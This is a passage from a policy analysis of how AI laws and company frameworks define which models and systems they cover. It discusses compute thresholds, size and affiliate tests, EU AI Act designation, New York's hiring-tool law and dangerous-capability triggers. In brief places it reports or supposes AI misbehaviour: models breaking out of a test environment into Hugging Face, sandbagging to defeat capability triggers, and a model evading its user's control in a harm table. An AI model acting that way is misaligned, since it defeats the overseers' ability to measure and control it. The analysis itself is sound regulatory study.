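| SB 1047, May 2024 | Covered | Covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| SB 1047, final text | Covered | Covered | Outside | Outside |
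| RAISE, 2025 text | Covered | Covered | Outside | Outside |
| SB 53, amended RAISE and SB 315 | All duties | Lighter duties | Outside | Outside |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large tier | Lowest tier | Outside | Outside |
| Korea's decree | Depends on two judgements | Depends on two judgements | Outside | Outside |

Only the May 2024 draft covers all four. Cedar's coverage is only probable because the draft's test was what one could expect from the *quantity of computing*, and no one would expect much from 5 × 10²⁴ operations without knowing about the teacher.

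Birch benefits most from the size tests. It trained a larger model than most companies can afford to train, yet it avoids the heavier duties in every state and in the federal bill because it sells almost nothing. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that Ilya Sutskever co-founded, is a real example of such a company. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. If the FRONTIER Act joined its two measures with "or", Birch would move up to the large tier. The change would add few harmless small firms to that tier, because the size test applies only to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

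### What a count of training operations misses

Rowan and Cedar illustrate two weaknesses of a compute test. Efficiency gains reduce the number of operations needed for a given skill, and distillation shifts most of the computation to a teacher model, whose operations do not count towards the student's total. Both make dangerous abilities available below a fixed threshold.

A third weakness is that training-compute thresholds do not count computation at the time of use. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce a token, so a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴. If the model reasons for 20,000 tokens per attempt and keeps the best of 50 attempts, the same question takes 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, a thousand times as many. Its answers to hard problems may be far better, but its training compute has not changed. A developer can also stay below 10²⁶ training operations,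 with much the same ability, by training a smaller model and letting it reason for longer.

Defenders of compute thresholds, including the policy researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, reply that the threshold is only a first filter for selecting models that deserve a closer look, not a measure of danger. Compute suits that purpose well. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that compute is easy to quantify and verify, and developers know it earlier than any test score.

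The reply is correct but incomplete, because a filter followed by a closer look is a conjunctive rule. Suppose the compute test catches 70% of dangerous models and later evaluation identifies 95% of those it examines. Together they find 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5%, and even a perfect evaluation could not raise the total above 70%. The first filter should therefore have a low threshold, so that it misses few dangerous models, and the evaluation can then exclude the harmless ones. American legislators instead chose a high threshold, which was about ten times the compute of the most advanced models that existed when the Assembly committee analysed SB 1047.

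The American definitions also lack a closer examination of the model itself. After the compute test, they use revenue or spending, which cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. The laws require large developers to assess their own models for dangerous capabilities, but those assessments affect a covered developer's duties and don't determine who is covered. The self-certified exemption in the early version of SB 1047 was closer to a second stage, but it failed because developers had to use it before they had a model to test.

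### Size tests and affiliates

Size tests exist mainly to spare small firms, because writing a risk framework and paying an auditor cost roughly the same whether a company has fifty employees or fifty thousand. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Franklin defends the FRONTIER Act by arguing that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

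The argument is weaker than it sounds while a run of 10²⁶ operations costs more than $100 million, because a company that can pay that much is not small by ordinary standards. It becomes stronger as prices fall. In the fifth year of the table above, the run costs $24 million, which many start-ups could afford. SB 53 would then still require a start-up to publish a transparency report and disclose critical incidents, whereas SB 1047's cost floor would have exempted it from all duties. Reducing small firms' duties therefore leaves fewer gaps than excluding their models.

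Revenue is a reasonable proxy for a company's ability to pay for compliance but a poor one for the danger its AI systems pose. Spending on AI development is somewhat related to both.

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan go further and argue that frontier rules should apply to companies rather than models, for instance to companies that spend a very large amount on AI research and development. Many of the risks come from what a company does before it releases anything, such as how it uses a model internally or protects the parameters from theft. A company also changes its models constantly, so it is not always clear where one model ends and the next begins. If the duties applied to the company, they would also cover its distilled or unusually efficient models.

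The American laws have moved only part of the way towards this. They rank companies by size, but only those that have trained at least one model above 10²⁶ operations. A company that spent $12 billion training fifty models of 9 × 10²⁵ operations each, and had them work together, would have used 4.5 × 10²⁷ operations in all but would be outside every American law discussed here. A test of spending alone would cover that company, but it would also cover a carmaker with a billion-dollar programme for self-driving software, and it would miss Cedar, whose model is cheap and whose maker is not otherwise covered. Company-based rules work well for large developers that keep each model small, but they do not help with small developers of capable models.

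A size test gives companies a reason to split into separate legal entities. If each entity's revenue were counted separately, Alder could set up a subsidiary that trained its models, charged nothing for them, and so had no revenue. This would cost little more than the fee for registering a company. The state laws prevent this by including the revenue of all affiliates, which they define as anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". Each of these three relationships covers a different corporate arrangement, and because they are joined by "or", Alder would have to avoid all three to keep its revenue from being counted with the subsidiary's.

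The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate is narrower, probably by accident. An entity is an affiliate if it controls another "through an intermediary", and the definition's other two alternatives also require an intermediary. Because the words "directly or indirectly" are missing, on a literal reading a subsidiary that Alder owned outright, with no holding company in between, would not be its affiliate. A court might well refuse to read the bill that way, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding those words.

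Affiliate clauses add up related companies' money but not their computing operations. Two sister companies could each contribute 6 × 10²⁵ operations to a single model, which would then exceed the threshold even though neither company had used enough computing by itself. New York and Illinois address this by defining "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. The definitions in California's SB 53 have no such clause. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 had gone further in one respect by directing courts to disregard corporate formalities where a developer had arranged its structure to avoid liability unreasonably.

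None of these clauses covers an investor that does not control the company. For example, a technology company with $200 billion in revenue could own 30% of Birch and supply all its chips, but if it did not control Birch, its revenue would not count and Birch would keep its lighter duties.

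## Presumptions, designation and exemptions in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also has a compute threshold, but a model that crosses it is only presumed to be covered, and its developer can try to rebut that presumption. Officials can also designate a model below the threshold. For AI used in sensitive decisions such as hiring, the Act lists the uses it covers, but the company that makes a system with a listed use can exempt it through its own assessment. Those rules do not apply until December 2027, so there is no European evidence yet on how companies will assess themselves, but New York City has used a partly self-assessed definition since 2023.

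### Two routes to systemic risk

The Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models fall on the providers of models "with systemic risk". (A provider is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.) These companies must test their models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under the classification rule, which the European Commission's *Article 51* reproduces, a model belongs to this category if

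- it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models; *or*
- the European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes this threshold as sufficient but not necessary. The Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress requires it, and may lower it as well as raise it, unlike the official who would run the American FRONTIER Act.

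The second route is a backstop for what compute misses. In the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, officials accept that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding". (Scaffolding is software around a model that helps it to plan and use tools.) Annex XIII of the Act, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, lists what the Commission must take into account before it designates a model:

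- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the annex presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users have access
- the number of registered end-users

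The Commission weighs these factors together, as some American courts weighed purpose and substance in tax cases. Since neither "and" nor "or" joins the factors, a developer cannot work out which one to fail or what avoiding designation would take. It also cannot be sure whether its model will be designated. The Commission has said in an answer about AI agents that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive", so one factor may be enough.

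Of the four invented developers in the American comparison, Alder, Birch and Rowan all cross the EU threshold. Birch's tiny revenue makes no difference, since this part of the Act has no size test. Cedar's distilled model took only 5 × 10²⁴ operations, so no presumption applies, but the Commission could designate it for its test results or, if enough Europeans use the app, for its reach.

Both routes require the model to be general-purpose, so the Commission could not designate a model that only designs proteins, however dangerous it was. The definition of a general-purpose model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* quotes, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market".

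That exclusion became a practical concern in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Huxiu's commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that a developer could claim that unreleased models fall outside the Act. That claim is weaker for a model the developer means to release, because the duty to notify the Commission can begin before training does. The Act does appear to leave a gap for models that a company keeps for its own use.

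### Notification, rebuttal and the burden of proof

The procedure, which the European Commission's *Article 52* sets out, runs as follows for a model that meets the first condition:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will.
2. With the notification, it may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks.
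3. If the arguments fall short, the Commission must reject them, and the model counts as one with systemic risk.

If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model when it finds out. It can also designate a model on its own initiative, or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the panel has 60 independent experts and had recently held its first meeting when enforcement began. The provider of a designated model can ask for reassessment after six months, but only with objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

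Suppose the developer of Finch, the weak model with few users, plans to train it on poor data using 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer knows before training that the model will cross the threshold, so the two weeks begin then. With no test results yet, the developer can offer only forecasts or results from smaller versions, which the Commission may well find insufficient. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) adds that the argument must rest on the model's capabilities, so Finch's lack of users would probably not help.

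Below 10²⁵ operations, the Commission has to show that a model belongs in the category, so the model stays out if the evidence is inconclusive. A developer who trims a training run to 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations therefore avoids the automatic duty to notify and shifts the burden of proof to the Commission, but does not gain an exemption. Trimming is less valuable here than under the American laws, where the same reduction takes the model out of scope. How much less depends on whether the Commission uses its power to designate models below the threshold.

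No designation or decision on a rebuttal appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence about how designation or rebuttal works, because the Commission has had enforcement powers only since 2 August. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A successful rebuttal might also never become public, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not the arguments that kept a model off it.

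The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, so the office must already have had some view of who belonged in the category. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and, according to Huxiu, more than 30 other companies. The Commission has not published the full list.

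### The 2025 guidelines

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently, but sets no numerical threshold for either. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations *and* it can generate language, images from text or video from text.

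PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* relates the threshold of 10²³ operations to a model with about a billion parameters and a large data set. By the usual formula, such a model reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission looked at eight existing models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. Their training took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold falls within that range.

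The output criterion excludes large models built for other tasks, such as playing chess or forecasting the weather. If the Commission had joined the two criteria with "or", the rule would have covered those models and also every small program that generates text. The two-part test is only "indicative", however. A model trained with more than 10²³ operations that only transcribes speech meets both criteria, but the guidelines treat it as too narrow to be general-purpose. A smaller model can count if it is unusually general. The Stack, quoting the law firm Crowell, reports that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

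An indicative test lets the provider decide first whether a rule covers its model, so when a document is missing, it is hard to tell why. In August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 of the training-data summaries that providers of general-purpose models must publish, and identified another 20 that appeared to be missing. Some of the 20 may be clear breaches, while others may be missing because the provider does not think its model is general-purpose.

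Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company cannot find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that businesses that make small modifications should not be "unduly burdened".

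A third of the original compute is a high threshold. The 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek fine-tuned in 2025 was originally trained on about 18 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. A third of that is about 1.2 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek's fine-tuning used roughly 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations, some 1,500 times less than the threshold, although it greatly improved the model's performance in mathematics. If three companies in turn each added 30% of the original compute, they would nearly double the total without any of them becoming a provider.

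Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, arrange modifications on a scale that runs from rewording prompts, through connecting the model to a company's documents, to fine-tuning and distillation. Many modifications at the lower end involve no training, so a compute test cannot detect them. They propose a hybrid test that combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured check for risks that the change adds or makes worse. A drafter who adopted it would still have to decide whether to join the two parts with "and" or "or". Under "or", the risk check would cover a modification that removes a model's safeguards using little compute, whereas under "and" it could only exempt modifications that exceed the compute threshold.

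The one-third rule is easier to defend as a way of dividing labour. The original provider keeps its duties, and a hospital that adapts a chatbot can hardly repeat the tests OpenAI ran. The guidelines are also stricter about shrinking a model than about adjusting it. Technology's Legal Edge explains that a smaller variant still counts as general-purpose if the larger model behind it met the test, so a provider cannot avoid the 10²³ threshold by distilling a model.

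### Which systems are high-risk

The rules for general-purpose models concern the model itself, while a separate part of the Act concerns what people use AI for. That part sets duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways a system can qualify as high-risk.

The way for products has two cumulative criteria. The system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under listed EU laws on goods such as lifts, toys and medical devices, *and* those laws must require an outside body to assess the product. The other way is a list of uses in Annex III, which includes hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, policing and border control. A listed system escapes if it does not pose a significant risk of harm, and the Act treats that as true where the system is meant for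 any one of four things:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a human has already completed
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
- a task that prepares for an assessment

None of the four helps a system that profiles people. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance their reliability or performance at work. Written as a formula, the whole definition is

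high-risk = (listed product and outside assessment) or (listed use and (profiling or none of the four conditions))

The next table applies it to some tools that a recruiter might use.

| Hiring tool | Condition it could rely on | Profiling? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converts CVs to a standard layout | Narrow procedural task | No | No |
| Corrects the grammar of a recruiter's finished report | Improves completed work | No | No |
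| Flags past decisions that depart from a recruiter's usual pattern, for a manager to review | Detects patterns | Arguably, of the recruiter | Disputable |
| Translates applications before a recruiter reads them | Preparatory task | No | No |
| Scores each applicant's likely performance, for a recruiter to consider | Preparatory task, arguably | Yes | Yes |

Unlike the exemption for cluster munitions, this one requires only one condition to be met, so a maker can pick whichever its product comes closest to meeting. The profiling override removes much of this freedom. Without it, the maker of the scoring tool could say that the score only prepares for a human decision, which is another form of the "human veneer" described in the discussion of avoidance. The override means the tool would have to stop evaluating applicants to qualify for the exemption, and customers buy it to do that evaluation.

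The override is less useful for systems that do not evaluate individuals. A program that summarises the evidence in a court case for a judge could influence the outcome without profiling anyone, and its provider might describe summarising as a preparatory task to claim the exemption.

### How a provider assesses itself out

Providers apply the exemption themselves, without advance approval from an official. A provider that thinks a listed system is not high-risk must write down its assessment before selling the system, register itself and the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to a national authority on request. An authority that disagrees can order the provider to comply, and can fine a provider that misclassified the system to get around the rules.

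The European Commission was due to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026. It published only a draft in May, the *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which was still not final when enforcement of the other rules began. Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high risk AI systems* reports that officials would assess interconnected systems as a whole, so a company could not avoid the rules by splitting a scoring tool into a "procedural" module and a "preparatory" one. Officials would also read the exemption narrowly and case by case.

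These provisions depend heavily on enforcement. National authorities, not the AI Office, will supervise most high-risk systems. 高 notes that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their chosen national contact point, although the deadline had passed the previous August.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The Commission had proposed abolishing registration for systems that their providers judge exempt from the high-risk rules. The final text kept registration as "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability, but shortened the form. Providers no longer have to summarise their grounds for the exemption or list the countries where they sell the system.

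Companies still have to name the condition they rely on, so the public will be able to see that a company calls its product a preparatory tool, but not why. An authority can ask for the full assessment, but a rejected applicant or a journalist cannot. The change may also affect the exemption itself. The Commission has to delete any of the four conditions if "concrete and reliable evidence" shows that this is necessary to maintain protection, and summaries of companies' reasoning would have been an easy source of such evidence.

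For products, the omnibus narrowed the term "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, *or* if its failure would endanger health and safety. Software used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes does not qualify, unless its failure would be dangerous. Suppose a lift company adds AI that sends cars where people are waiting. The software is a safety component if a fault could open the doors between floors, but not if a fault could only make people wait longer. The provider determines the intended purpose, so without the failure criterion it could avoid the definition by describing the software as a convenience.

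The omnibus also tightened the second criterion for products. An outside assessment no longer counts if the product needs it solely for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. Machinery is now handled separately, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

The delay may be the most valuable change for companies. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for products. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. According to the omnibus, a company that lawfully sells a single copy before the deadline can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. American gunmakers had a similar reason to raise output before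 the 1994 ban, but they had to manufacture every exempt rifle in advance, whereas a software company needs only one early sale. Having to avoid significant design changes is a real constraint on AI products, because their makers update them constantly, but how much it limits them depends on which changes officials regard as significant.

### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, leaves companies to decide for themselves whether its definition covers them. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor check it for racial and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. Penalties are $500 to $1,500 per violation.

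The city council wrote the law to cover tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, then narrowed those words in its final rule of April 2023. A tool meets the definition only if the employer

- relies solely on the tool's output, with no other factors considered; *or*
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion; *or*
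- uses the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement.

The list uses "or", but each item is hard to satisfy. If an employer gives the tool's score a weight of 34% and an interview and work experience 33% each, the law applies. It stops applying if the employer moves one percentage point from the score to the interview. A criterion's weight also doesn't measure its influence on the result. If the score counts for 40% and the interview for 60%, but scores range from 0 to 100 while interviewers give nearly everyone between 70 and 80, the score can shift an applicant's total by up to 40 points and the interview usually by no more than 6. The tool then determines most rankings, even though the definition doesn't cover it.

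The same rule broadened the definition in one respect. The department deleted an earlier draft's requirement that developers refine a technique through cross-validation or with training and testing data. But covering more techniques makes no difference to an employer whose use of the tool falls outside the three situations.

In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the audit reports and notices to candidates that the law requires. They found 18 audit reports (4.6% of employers) and 13 notices (3.3%).

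The study cannot establish whether these figures reflect mass disobedience. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have arranged its hiring or its reading of the rule so that the tool falls outside it, may never have heard of the law, or may be ignoring it. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because these cases look the same from outside. Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used covered tools. If 5% did, about 20 owed an audit, and 18 audits would be nearly full compliance. If half did, the compliance rate would be about 9%.

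The discretion may also skew which audits are published. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, and American employment lawyers often treat a figure below 0.8 as a warning sign. The tools may be fair, but an employer with a bad result has a reason to conclude that the law does not cover its tool, in which case it does not have to publish anything.

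A register like the European one would distinguish some of these cases, because a company that decided it was exempt would have to register and state the ground for its exemption. New York's law requires nothing of an employer that decides it is not covered. The European register still misses providers who think their systems are not on the Annex III list at all, because they do not have to register.

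The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit examined the city department that enforces the law. The department relied on complaints and had received two in two years. Candidates can hardly complain about a tool if nobody has told them about it, and when auditors called the city's 311 helpline to report a problem with one, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Department staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors could not confirm these cases because whether the law applied depended on how much weight each employer gave to the tool's score.

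## Dangerous-capability triggers

Most of the criteria so far are things a regulator can count without running the model, such as operations, revenue or users. A capability trigger instead applies when a model can perform a specified dangerous task. Its drafters name the task, choose a test for it, and decide which result triggers which duties. The flaw-finding criterion in the invented audit rule is a simple example, with a set test and a threshold of 50%.

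AI companies wrote the first of these triggers for themselves. Anthropic's original policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. GovAI adds that such frameworks have since served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

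A trigger can be a score on a particular test, or it can be a general description of a skill that leaves the evaluation to whoever applies the rule. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* suggests that specific criteria suit agency regulations better than statutes, because an agency can update them more easily than a legislature can.

### The two definitions in Executive Order 14110

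President Biden's executive order of October 2023, number 14110, contained two definitions of a "dual-use foundation model". The main one covered a model only if it met all of these criteria:

- its training data is broad
- it generally uses self-supervision, meaning that it learns from raw data without human labels
- it has "at least tens of billions of parameters"
- it is applicable across a wide range of contexts
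- it performs very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, economic security, or public health or safety

The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. The words "such as" introduced them, so other dangers could also count, but the definition covered only a narrow range of models. The parameter criterion was probably the easiest to avoid, since a developer could distil a large model into one with eight billion parameters.

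Two phrases in the order made the last criterion harder to avoid. One included models that someone could easily give the dangerous skill. The other included models even if they had safeguards meant to stop users from using that skill, so a developer could not avoid the definition by training a model to refuse dangerous requests.

The Commerce Department was supposed to turn this definition into technical conditions. Until it did, companies had to report under the interim compute test described earlier, with its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The department had not finished when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the interim test was the only one companies used. It covered a different group of models than the definition did, as four hypothetical models show.

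| Model | Main definition | Interim test |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, 200 billion parameters, 2 × 10²⁶ operations, no dangerous skill | Outside | Covered |
| General-purpose, 70 billion parameters, 6 × 10²⁴ operations, helps beginners make pathogens | Covered | Outside |
| Protein designer, 3 billion parameters, 10²⁴ operations | Outside | Covered |
| Distilled, 8 billion parameters, 10²³ operations, automates cyberattacks | Outside | Outside |

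Joining the two definitions with "or" would have covered the first three models. It still would not have covered the last, even though that model is skilled at cyberattacks, one of the dangers listed in the order.

### "Catastrophic risk" in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act

In California's SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act, compute and company size decide which developers have duties. The term "catastrophic risk" then decides which dangers those developers must look for. The U.S. House of Representatives bill follows California's definition closely. A risk is catastrophic only if it meets every one of these criteria:

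1. It is foreseeable and material.
2. The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.
3. The harm kills or seriously injures over 50 people, *or* destroys or damages property at a cost of over $1 billion.
4. The harm arises from a single incident.
5. In that incident the model gives help with a weapon that is "not publicly available", *or* commits a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, *or* evades the control of its developer or user.

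The bill also excludes risks from information already available elsewhere in much the same form. Each harm in the next table would fail just one of the requirements.

| Requirement that fails | Harm outside the definition |
|---|---|
| Foreseeable | A model evades its user's control in a way that no test or earlier case had suggested, and cuts the power to a hospital, where 80 people die |
| Material contribution | Terrorists kill 200 people with a pathogen after a model gives them an unpublished tip that they turn out not to need |
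| Scale | A nerve agent made with a model's unpublished advice kills 20 people and seriously injures 25 |
| Single incident | An unsupervised AI agent steals $2,000 from each of a million people over a year |
| Listed conduct | A faulty update to a program that sets drug doses kills 60 patients by accident |
| Help not publicly available | A model repeats a published recipe for a poison, which kills 100 people |

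Some of these results are open to argument. The bill does not define "incident", so a court might treat the year of thefts as a single incident. In the last case, the recipe is public, but a model's answers to a beginner's questions may not be. The exclusion applies to *information*, but the weapons criterion concerns *assistance*, and a model that explains why a step failed gives more assistance than the recipe does.

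Under the weapons criterion, a developer could also argue that its model's help is already publicly available if people can download another model that gives the same help. The exclusion for public information prevents this argument by counting only sources "other than a foundation model", but the weapons criterion has no such wording. California avoids the problem by testing whether the assistance is "expert-level".

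California's list of weapons also omits cyber weapons. If a criminal directs every step of a cyberattack with a model's help, the model is acting under human oversight, so SB 53 would probably not count the risk as catastrophic. The federal bill would count it if the help was not publicly available.

Both texts separately require reports of "critical safety incidents", but California counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, while the federal bill counts any loss of control. California's extra condition probably explains why Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026) notes that state laws do not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

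Under the federal bill, a large developer must also set its own risk thresholds, assess whether each model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, and use the result in deciding whether to release the model or use it internally. The bill names the kinds of harm, but the developer chooses the test and the thresholds.

### What the companies' own triggers cover

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. OpenAI defines "severe" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These figures are far above those in SB 53. The tracked dangers are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

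The condition that a danger be measurable is the hardest to defend, because a danger is no smaller when nobody has a good test for it. But a company can hardly attach duties to a test result it cannot obtain. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* therefore places dangers that do not yet meet the conditions in "Research Categories", where the company works on better tests. One of them is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, which could keep the triggers for the tracked dangers from taking effect.

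Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which the company still listed as current in early December, has four thresholds:

- help for people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- help for a well-funded team to develop new ones
- AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge
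- AI that automates or greatly accelerates research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself

None of the four triggers covers cyberattacks. The third depends on how people use a system as well as what it can do, so a company could stay below it by restricting the system's access, but that would also reduce the danger.

For now, Anthropic tests the fourth threshold only on AI research. It would consider the threshold met in either of two situations. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In the second, Anthropic observes *or expects* AI progress at double the earlier rate, *and* automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. If capabilities, measured by effective training effort, would otherwise grow ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would make them grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

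Without the words "or expects", the policy would have required Anthropic to observe the doubling, and the trigger would not yet have taken effect. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

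Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company took precautions. Its September 2025 framework sets them for areas including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. The company also sets lower "alert thresholds" so that testers notice when a model is approaching a critical level. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for one cyber level but, in Google's judgement, not the critical level itself.

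| Company | How a danger qualifies | Trigger for cyberattacks? | Trigger for automated AI research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Meets all five conditions | Yes, at two levels | Yes |
| Anthropic | Appears among the four thresholds | No | Yes, with two alternative routes |
| Google DeepMind | Has a critical capability level | Yes | Yes |

In all three frameworks, a model that reaches any one threshold leads the company to consider the matching safeguards. Companies narrow the coverage mainly at an earlier stage, when they decide which dangers get a threshold. The duties also differ in strength. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following on its own.

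### When a company cannot rule a danger out

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, against theft of the model and its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company applied them because it could not clearly rule out that the model had passed the threshold requiring them, though it had not concluded that the model had done so. It had been able to rule this out for every earlier model. In one trial on planning how to acquire a biological weapon, people who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet.

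Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Since October 2024, the policy had also required an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold. If the tests were inconclusive, the company could not make that case, so the stricter safeguards applied.

OpenAI reasoned the same way about its Astra model. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, *or* if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Before it had finished testing Astra,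 OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not meet its stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent for risky actions.

Neither company changed a criterion. The burden of proof alone can widen coverage. Suppose that 100 models have measured flaw-finding scores spread evenly from 0% to 100%, that each model's true score is within 10 points of its measured score, and that the threshold is a true score of 50%. If a regulator must prove that a model exceeds the threshold, the rule covers the 40 models that measured above 60%. Coverage rises to the 60 models that measured above 40% if developers must instead prove that their models do not exceed it.

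The burden of proof also affects how hard a developer tries to measure the skill. If developers have to prove safety, the rule still covers a model whose result is inconclusive, so the developer of a model that measured 43% has a reason to run a better test. The EU's presumption for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations creates a similar incentive by law, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI judged their own evidence.

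Shifting the burden of proof to the developer does not fix a conjunctive definition, because a developer that has to rule out "A and B" needs to rule out only one of them. Nobody can prove with certainty that a model lacks a skill, so a rule that demanded certainty would cover every capable model. Anthropic's policy instead calls for a case that the model is "sufficiently far" from the threshold, which leaves the company to decide what is sufficient.

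### Executive Order 14409

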